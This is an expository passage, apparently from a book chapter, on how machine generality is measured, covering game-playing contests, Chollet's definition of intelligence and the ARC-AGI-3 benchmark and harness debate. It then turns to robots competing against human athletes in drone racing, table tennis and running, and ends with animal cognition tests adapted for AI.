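Developers prepared Deep Blue, AlphaZero and the Atari programs for the games they played, either by hand or through long practice. Another way to measure generality is to test programs on games that neither they nor their developers have seen. Such contests began in 2005 and differ mainly in how much a program learns about the rules before it starts.

### Contests that supplied the rules

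In Stanford University's General Game Playing competition, developers did not know which games their programs would play. Before each match, the organisers sent each program the rules in a logical notation called Game Description Language. The rules specified the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the score for each outcome. The program had a short time to study them and then a fixed time for each move, and its developers could not help.

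The earliest winners analysed the rules to construct a formula for judging positions, much as Deep Blue's programmers had done by hand. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no such formula. It plays a large number of fast, mostly random games from the current position and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

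Q + C · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average result after that move, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has reached the position, and C is a constant. As in AlphaZero's later rule, which added a neural network's judgement, the second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried.

The General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014, used simple arcade games. Programs received no written rules but had 40 milliseconds to try out actions in a simulator of the game before choosing one. Tree search won again. In 2017 the organisers added a contest in which programs had no simulator and had to learn by playing, and the entries did little better than random play. Success in both earlier competitions had depended on exact rules, either written down or built into a simulator. A program could handle almost any game given such rules and still be unable to work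 out the rules of an unfamiliar one.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a known game is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 before it beat the world champions. Its opponents had reached a similar level within a few years, so they had learned far more from each game. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

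intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)],

where difficulty means how far the task departs from what the system has already met. Chollet measures all these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would produce certain results, and no general procedure can calculate those lengths. The formula can therefore guide the design of a test, but nobody can use it directly to score a machine.

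One objection to Chollet's measure is that people who use machines mostly want skill. A passenger gains nothing from a taxi having learned to drive in only a few miles. The measure matters more when the taxi encounters something outside its training, such as a police officer directing traffic in an unusual way, but it measures one valuable property, and a machine could be very useful without it.

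Prior knowledge and experience are also hard to define. Evolution gave people a great deal of knowledge before birth, and a language model has read more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Counting all that reading makes the model look very inefficient, but counting only what happens during the test leaves out the practice that Chollet wanted to account for.

Chollet designed tasks that need only "core knowledge", which people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. This makes comparisons with people fairer but ties the test to human ways of thinking, so a machine that learned quickly from different starting assumptions could do badly. Chollet accepts this limit because he does not think a useful test can cover every possible task.

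### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

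Better reasoning explains part of this rise, but the models had probably also trained on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into colours using the code for ARC puzzles, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes millions of times, so that the type of puzzle is familiar even though each hidden puzzle is new.

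The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts.

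Nobody tells the player what the goal is, what the keys do or what the objects are. AI models receive only the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and an explanation of how to submit an action. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some introductory ones.

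The designers checked that each game was new by considering whether one program could solve both it and another game while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The designers published 25 games and kept 110 private, much as designers of tests based on animal research hide their tasks. The private games are harder and use different mechanics. Half of them form the "semi-private" set, which is used for most published scores and has some risk of leaking because the games pass through AI companies' servers. The other half are for ARC Prize's competition.

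### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions a player needs to complete a level it has never seen, including those it spends on finding out the rules. If a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual harness for the games, also gives 115%.

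Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. The game's score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A player that completes only the first three levels can therefore get at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays.

The testers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a slower success would earn less than 4% of the credit for that level. But a stopped model also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight, so the rule could lower the score of a model that starts slowly by more than the paper suggests.

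### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of ten members of the public completed every level on their first attempt. A typical person may not solve every game. The designers revised or dropped games that fewer than two people could finish, so the 100% figure is partly a result of how they chose the games. The tests still show that people can solve the games without special training.

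The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A machine that scores 60% could therefore be well short of the baseline and still better than the average tester.

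The test conditions may have made people look less efficient than they could be. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, but no bonus for using fewer actions. They had about 20 minutes per game, whereas a model can compute between actions for as long as its budget allows, without penalty.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

At the March release, the best official score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In a game with five levels, completing only the first at human efficiency earns 6.7%, so a model would score about 0.50% by doing that in one game out of 13. The models could hardly play, so squaring alone doesn't explain the low score.

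The launch figures were lower still, because ARC Prize then used the second-best of the ten people as the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. ARC Prize switched to the median in April, which probably explains why Opus 4.6's score doubled.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. A model could score 30% by finishing every level with about 1.8 times the baseline number of actions, or by playing 30% of the games perfectly and failing the rest. The evidence suggests that the second is closer to the truth. Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them with at least human efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally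 plays about as efficiently as people do.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness, the same type of minimal software that ARC Prize uses for every model. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

### What a harness adds

A harness, also called scaffolding, is the software that connects a model to its task. A language model takes in text or images and produces a reply, but it retains nothing between requests. The harness controls which of the model's earlier moves and reasoning are sent back to it with each request, and whether it can use tools such as a calculator or a program that searches for solutions.

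OpenAI examined the official harness in July because Sol had done much worse than expected. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 frames.

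OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder semi-private games, so the higher score doesn't put Sol ahead.

The Provider Adapter gives models the same kind of memory. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

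| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the lowest is 96.7%, so picking the best made little difference. Memory mattered far more than extra reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", there was presumably little private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain from memory probably came from better handling of the history.

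The adapter also reduced the cost of the best run from $26,098 to $18,817. Astra is efficient in actions, which is what ARC-AGI-3 measures, but this run still cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Harnesses can also contain a person's solution to the problem. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses for three games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The paper concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. That is a little too strong, since neither game was among the three the researchers were given and the harness still worked on one of them. But a harness that helps in one new game and not in another is poor evidence of generality.

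Adding features to an agent does not always help. ARC Prize describes a June competition entry called "forge" that could generate several possible actions, score them and act cautiously when unsure, but its best run had all these features switched off.

### What ARC Prize and OpenAI conclude

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings customers use. It cites the 99.9% as proof that Astra has reached the top of the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that news reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

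ARC Prize originally refused to report official scores with provider-specific harnesses, but it now publishes scores both with and without them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply in which Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This seems right. People remember what they worked out on earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other.

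With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but it accepts that Astra has passed the human baseline. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. TNW reports that OpenAI used the result to declare the start of the AGI era. The score cannot support that claim, even on Chollet's own definition, because it counts Astra's actions in each game but not its earlier training.

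Astra's 99.9% leaves almost no room for a higher score, and the main news since September has come from ARC Prize's competition for open-source systems. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, reports the results of 4 December 2026. The initiative came second among 4,923 teams on ARC-AGI-3, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner and almost 12 ahead of the third team. It also won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access. Four teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached in earlier years.

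### New games, familiar types of game

Keeping the games private does not stop developers from training a model on similar ones. Opus 5 is the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

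Astra's large gain also did not extend to the Intelligence Index, a combination of other tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. It scored the same at launch as the model it replaced, according to TNW. Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may not hold on the newer tests. Both results are reasons to try Astra on unfamiliar kinds of games before treating 99.9% as a measure of how well it learns in general, though neither proves that anyone prepared it for ARC-AGI-3.

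*DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of newly made text games, offers a different explanation for the low scores in March, which is that much of the difficulty may have been in reading the grid. It imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, completed every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The text was a form of outside help, since it left the model less to perceive. But the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and the text versions lost some of the spatial logic, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difficulty came from reading the grid.

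This fits poorly with ARC Prize's view that perception was not what limited models. ARC Prize based that view partly on the game that Opus 4.6 solved with Duke's harness, which let the model write code to extract information from its earlier moves. The harness may have helped the model read the grid as well as remember its moves.

Language models have also finished commercial games. OpenAI says that Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but had completed *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone and beaten the card game *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer. Because the web has many guides to both games, a better test of unfamiliar play is a randomised challenge that Sol beat in *Slay the Spire 2*. That game came out after Sol's training data ended, although knowledge of the first game would have helped. These are all single successes, like the desert race. OpenAI does not compare them with runs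 using less scaffolding, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the model.

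## Robots against human athletes

Unlike a program in a video game, a robot in a physical sport has to track real objects and move real weight quickly. Robots have now beaten champion drone racers, professional table tennis players and the human half-marathon record. How much each result shows about a robot's ability depends on where its sensors were, what it had practised and how much people helped.

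### Swift and the drone-racing champions

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots fly small four-propeller aircraft through a course of gates, often at more than 100 km/h. Each pilot wears a headset that shows video from the drone's camera. In a 2019 contest for autonomous drones, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Later systems flew at expert speed, but they relied on cameras around the track to measure their exact position, which human pilots don't have access to.

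Swift, from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, raced with only the sensors and computer it carried. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways it located itself. One program combined camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation to estimate how the drone had moved. Errors in this estimate build up, especially at high speed, when the images blur. A neural network found the corners of the gates in the images, and Swift used a map of the gates to calculate its position from those corners and correct the accumulated error.

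A small neural network then flew the drone. It took in 31 numbers, which gave the drone's position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It put out the total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. Swift learned this policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash,

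where dₜ is the distance to the next gate at step t and λ₁ sets how much progress counts. The other terms reward keeping the gate in view, reward smooth commands and penalise crashes. One hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

A policy trained only this way flew the real drone badly. The researchers then flew the drone on the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position. They measured how its sensor readings and movements differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further. Swift needed external cameras to prepare for this track but not to race on it. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this preparation to the human pilots' week of practice.

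Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, a two-time winner of another international title; and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

The fastest time is better evidence of Swift's speed than the 15 wins in 25 races. A drone with an even chance of winning each race would win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time. Only two of Swift's ten losses came from flying more slowly than the pilot, while four came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent. Swift could not detect its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

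Some of Swift's advantage had little to do with flying skill. It took 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the start about 120 milliseconds before them. It could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. The quick start probably explains about a quarter of the half-second lead. Swift gained much of the rest in tight turns, where it flew a shorter line than the pilots.

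Kaufmann and colleagues say that Swift could fail if the track looked different from how it had looked in training, for example because the lighting had changed. Human pilots cope with such changes, and they can also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash.

### Racing in a hall without external cameras

A drone-racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 did not allow external cameras even during preparation. Every autonomous drone had the same hardware, with one forward-facing camera, and the organisers did not let teams measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology, which flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds and reached about 100 km/h. The best autonomous drones in a 2016 competition had managed 0.6 metres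 per second (about 2 km/h).

The Delft team trained its network in a simulator that randomly varied the drone's physical properties, for most versions by 40% or more, so that the network would work even if the real drone differed from the simulated one. After a crash or repair, the team corrected the camera's angle by comparing where the gates appeared in the drone's footage with where they should have appeared. The drone once finished both laps even though interference had corrupted half of its images, but it crashed in a flight where 75% were corrupted.

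The Delft drones then beat three human world champions in a knockout. None of the three pilots recorded a finishing time against them, and in the final neither side did, so the results were less one-sided than the wins suggest. Delft's drone was clearly faster when it finished, with an official time of 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, compared with 19.14 seconds for the fastest human in the other knockout races.

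One of the team's fastest drone-racing policies completed five of seven flights. At that rate, a drone would finish three races in a row only 36% of the time. A slower policy took about 23 seconds but completed 88% of 43 flights. A lap record measures only speed, but anyone who wants to use such a drone for deliveries also needs to know its completion rate.

Delft's result depended heavily on its particular system, as the other autonomous entries did much worse. Drones from two other teams failed to record a time in their knockout races and lost to human pilots. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h for another entry in the solo time trial, less than half of Delft's. *On Your Own* (2025) claims that a drone flew at the level of a professional pilot in halls without external tracking, but that drone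 had a stereo camera, which makes distances easier to judge.

Delft's drone depended on square gates, whereas people can fly through new shapes without training on them. It also could not detect other aircraft, and in a race between four autonomous drones it caught up with a slower one and flew into it. Racing pilots have to share the course, so a fast solo lap does not test all of their skill.

### From amateur to expert table tennis

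Engineers have used table tennis to test robots since 1983. The ball is light, fast and often spinning, and the opponent tries to put it where the robot will miss. Many early robots only kept friendly rallies going or played with modified equipment that limited speed and spin.

In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot played full table tennis matches against 29 people it had not played before and won 13. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) reports that the robot beat every beginner and 55% of intermediate players but lost to all of the most advanced players. It used an ordinary industrial arm on rails, and 20 motion-capture cameras tracked the opponent's bat. The results by skill level are more useful than the overall win rate of 45%, which would have been higher with more beginners among the opponents.

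Ace, a robot from Sony's research division Sony AI, has since reached professional level. Nine ordinary cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and software combines their views to calculate its position. Three other units measure spin, using moving mirrors to keep the ball in view of a telephoto lens (Sony AI, 2026). Each unit has an event-based sensor behind the lens, in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. The system can measure spin up to 700 times a second by following the logo printed on the ball.

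Spin matters because it bends the ball's path through the air and changes how it bounces. At its best, the April 2025 version returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports spin of more than 160 turns per second in expert play, so the robot's 75% return rate applies to less than half of that range.

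The table tennis robot Ace has an arm with eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Project leader Peter Dürr says in Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that competitive shots require at least eight joints: three for the racket's position, two for its angle and three for the speed and strength of the shot.

Ace learned its strokes in simulation, starting from ball movements recorded in human play. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) explains that training used two neural networks. The policy chose actions from sensor readings with realistic errors, like those in a match, while the critic judged how good each action was using the exact state of the simulated ball. These better judgements helped the policy learn to combine its imperfect readings and anticipate the ball's path. Sony AI then discarded the critic and used the policy on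 the real arm without further training. For serves, it searched separately through possible movements and tested the best ones on the robot.

Ace's whole system takes about 20 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 230 for an elite human player. A ball travelling at a constant 20 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and 4.6 metres in 230, much more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. A person therefore has to start responding to a fast shot before seeing it, by predicting it from the opponent's movements. Ace has more time to react to the ball itself, so it can win points with less anticipation.

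### Ace's matches against professionals

In April 2025 the table tennis robot Ace beat three of five elite players, who had each played for more than ten years and trained for about 20 hours a week on average. It lost both matches against professionals, though Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026) notes that it won one game against them. Ace beat its first professional in December 2025 and lost to another.

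Sony AI then improved the simulation with data from those matches, enlarged the neural networks, fitted stronger motors to two joints and cut the delay in detecting the ball. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of 24 best-of-three matches played against eight professionals between February and April 2026. In the table, Ace's score comes first, semicolons separate matches, "lost" marks Ace's defeats, and W and M stand for women and men.

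| Date | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Game scores | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Feb | Nagao (W) | 195 | 3 of 3 | 11–4, 11–7; 11–9, 11–8; 11–5, 11–8 | No |
| 26 Feb | Shiomi (W) | 32 | 3 of 4 | 11–6, 11–4; 11–9, 10–11, 7–11 (lost); 11–7, 11–8; 11–5, 9–11, 11–0 | No |
| 4 Mar | Ono (M) | 296 | 0 of 3 | 9–11, 7–11 (lost); 7–11, 5–11 (lost); 6–11, 5–11 (lost) | No |
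| 18 Mar | Shiomi (W) | 32 | 2 of 2 | 11–10, 11–7; 11–3, 11–3 | No |
| 18 Mar | Okano (M) | 179 | 2 of 2 | 11–5, 11–5; 11–0, 11–3 | No |
| 25 Mar | Kihara (W) | 13 | 3 of 3 | 11–1, 11–3; 11–6, 11–2; 11–6, 6–11, 11–5 | Yes |
| 25 Mar | Ryuzaki (M) | 99 | 1 of 3 | 11–3, 11–2; 9–11, 7–11 (lost); 11–5, 7–11, 9–11 (lost) | Yes |
| 25 Mar | Igarashi (M) | 211 | 1 of 2 | 11–8, 5–11, 10–11 (lost); 11–10, 11–5 | Yes |
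| 21 Apr | Hirano (W) | 5 | 2 of 2 | 11–6, 11–3; 11–3, 11–7 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. Its record was almost the same with external umpires (7 of 10) as without them (10 of 14), so lenient umpiring is unlikely to explain its success. Four games ended 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead. According to Nature Asia, the 2025 matches followed the rules of Japan's professional league, which may explain the 11–10 scores.

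Sony AI announced in April that Ace had beaten all three of its new professional opponents at least once in March. That was true of the matches with external umpires, but the announcement left out Ace's three straight losses to Ono, which Sony AI classed as an internal assessment and published in June.

Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who once ranked fifth in the world, estimated after losing to Ace that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women, including all five against Kihara and Hirano, who were ranked 26th and 31st in the world in April. That record makes a top-ten place plausible, but none of Ace's opponents was ranked that high when they played.

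Her estimate of 50th among men looks too generous. Ace won only four of ten matches against men, none of whom had ever ranked above 99th. Ono, who beat it three times, was ranked 357th in April. Hirano thought male players with more power or better serves could break through its defence, which fits these results better.

### Cameras around the court and unfamiliar opponents

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, praised the achievement but told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" and that a person with two eyes stood little chance against cameras all round the court. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, replied in effect that the team had limited the robot's other advantages. He said it would be easy to build a machine that shot the ball back faster than anyone could return it, but that Ace's speed and reach are meant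 to be comparable to a skilled athlete's (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*).

Both points are reasonable. Ace's strokes are impressive even with external cameras, because the arm still has to hit a spinning ball accurately, but the cameras limit what its wins show about robots that have to move around. Before Ace could play in another sports hall, someone would have to install and calibrate its cameras there. DeepMind's AlphaStar had a similar advantage in StarCraft until it had to use a camera view, but Sony AI has not published matches in which Ace uses only cameras mounted on its arm.

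Ace also does little of the planning that Spranger wanted the contest to test. Its 2026 policy has nine kinds of shot, which combine three directions with three types of spin. The system samples from them during a match to make its play less predictable. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that most of the earlier version's learning concerned physical skill and that its tactics and strategy had room to improve.

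All the professionals in the table were facing Ace for the first time, except Shiomi in her second session. Players normally study an opponent's weaknesses before an important match, and against Ace they also lacked familiar cues. Mayuka Taira, the professional it beat in December, said she could not sense which shots it disliked. Hirano missed the psychological side of the game because she could not discourage the robot or guess what it was thinking.

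It is unclear how much of Ace's advantage would last once opponents had played it more. Assuming Sony AI lists the matches in order of play, Ryuzaki lost his first 3–11, 2–11 and won the next two, while Igarashi won his first and lost his second. Shiomi did worse in her second session than in her first. In Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong*, Dürr says that professionals are still very good at finding weaknesses. He has identified one himself, Ace's tendency to hit the ball soon after the bounce even when waiting would be better.

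A fairer test would let several professionals practise against one fixed version of Ace for a month and then play it for a prize. An amateur beat a top Go program after studying games in which another program had exposed its weakness. Table tennis professionals have not yet had a similar chance to study Ace, although Ace trained on shots from its earlier matches against professionals.

### The Beijing half-marathon

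On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot built by Honor, a Chinese phone maker, won Beijing's half-marathon for robots in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, 12% less than the human record of 57:20. It averaged about 25 km/h over the 21.1 kilometres. A year earlier the winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2:40:42, more than three times as long.

About 40% of the robots in the 2026 race steered themselves, according to the organisers, and people controlled the rest remotely. A remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the rules increased the times of such robots, and any increase above 4.4% was enough to make an autonomous robot the official winner.

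Help from people affected the 2025 result even more. Only six of the 21 robots that started the race finished it. Handlers ran beside them and could pick them up after a fall, and a team could replace a broken robot for a ten-minute penalty. Tiangong Ultra followed a signal from a device worn by a person running ahead of it. It fell once and needed three battery changes. Its time of 2:40:42 includes these interruptions, so the improvement by 2026 reflects fewer stops as well as faster running.

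Running a half-marathon fast is hard for a robot mainly because its motors heat up. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to the electric current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the force produces four times as much heat. A robot can tolerate that in a short sprint, but over 50 minutes it has to remove the heat or slow down. Honor used liquid cooling and gave its robot long legs. If each step covers about two metres, the robot also has to land and regain its balance more than 10,000 times.

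Running a road race requires little general competence. The course is known, the robot repeats nearly the same movement throughout, and it does not have to handle objects or decide what to do next. A robot could win the race and still be unable to open a door. Beating the human record is good evidence of strong motors, effective cooling and reliable balance on a road.

Honor's engineers argue that these improvements are useful beyond racing because lighter structures and better cooling could later help factory robots. They seem partly right, since a robot that carries boxes for a whole shift also has to stay cool and upright, and a long race exposes overheating and loose parts that a two-minute demonstration would not. But factory robots seldom need to run at 25 km/h, so measuring how long the same motors last under a factory worker's load would test the claim better.

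### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, tested a wider range of skills. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports 666 teams from 16 countries, with 2,056 robots in 51 events. Teams can enter different machines or software for each event, so a wider range of events doesn't mean each robot is more general. Scoring the same robot and policy across many events would measure generality better.

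Twelve teams competed in table tennis, a new event. The rules required robots to choose and play their shots without human control, but their view of the game came from ten motion-capture cameras, eight overhead and two near the net. According to Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final, and a team from Shanghai came third.

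Unlike Ace, whose arm slides on a fixed base, these humanoids had to keep their balance while swinging a racket. But they played other robots, so the final does not show how good they were by human standards. An AgiBot humanoid also rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening ceremony, but this was a showcase rather than a match, and a rally is much easier when the opponent is not trying to win the point.

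### RoboCup's goal for 2050

RoboCup is an international robotics competition that began in 1997. Its goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent winners of the football World Cup, under official rules, by the middle of the century.

Robots are still far from matching human footballers. In a three-a-side final in Beijing in June 2025, autonomous humanoids from Tsinghua University beat a team from China Agricultural University 5–3. The robots could find the ball, walk to it, kick it and often get up after a fall, but they moved slowly, and staff carried some of them off on stretchers. Google DeepMind described small football robots in 2024 that had learned to turn, kick and recover from falls quickly, but they played one against one, with external cameras tracking their positions.

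A robot that runs at 25 km/h along a road is fast enough for much of a football match, but a footballer also has to brake, turn on wet grass and control a moving ball while someone pushes from the side. Other players often block the view of the ball and of each other. Eleven robots would have to coordinate their movements without a person directing them, predict what the champions intend to do and adapt when they change their plan, all for 90 minutes. The robots would also need to tackle people without injuring them, which is a serious concern with heavy, fast-moving metal legs.

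The goal combines several abilities that the other contests test separately. Delft's drone used its own onboard vision but did not detect its rivals, Ace responds to an opponent but cannot leave its table, and the half-marathon robots did not need to handle a ball. A robot team that could play the champions on equal terms would therefore be much stronger evidence of physical competence than any of these wins, although its players might still be unable to do kitchen tasks.

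A single victory would still be a rather noisy measure of ability, because football matches have few goals. If the robots scored one goal per match on average and the champions two, and goals followed the Poisson distribution used earlier for crashes, the robots would win about 18% of matches. RoboCup would need a series of matches to show that its team was better, preferably with enough time between matches for the champions to study how the robots play.

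## Animal intelligence tests given to machines

A program that beats a Go champion may still fail at tasks a newly hatched chick can do. Comparative psychologists, who study how animals think and learn, have spent more than a century designing tests of these abilities. The tests need no language, and since 2019 AI researchers have turned many of them into benchmarks.

### How psychologists infer an ability from behaviour

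An animal cannot explain how it found food, so experimenters try to design tests in which only an animal with the ability being studied is likely to find it. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out three requirements for these tests. The animal must already have the basic skills the test depends on, such as walking, seeing shapes and wanting the food. It must need the ability being studied to succeed. The experimenters must also remove anything else that could lead it to the food, such as a scent trail in a maze.

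The best-known failure to rule out other explanations for an animal's success involved Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. He was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without noticing, and he failed when they did not know the answer.

Tests of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, show how experimenters rule out simpler explanations. Chicks imprint on an object they see soon after hatching, meaning they become attached to it and try to stay near it, so experimenters can use it instead of food to motivate them. The object moves behind one of two screens, and the experimenter records which screen the chick goes to.

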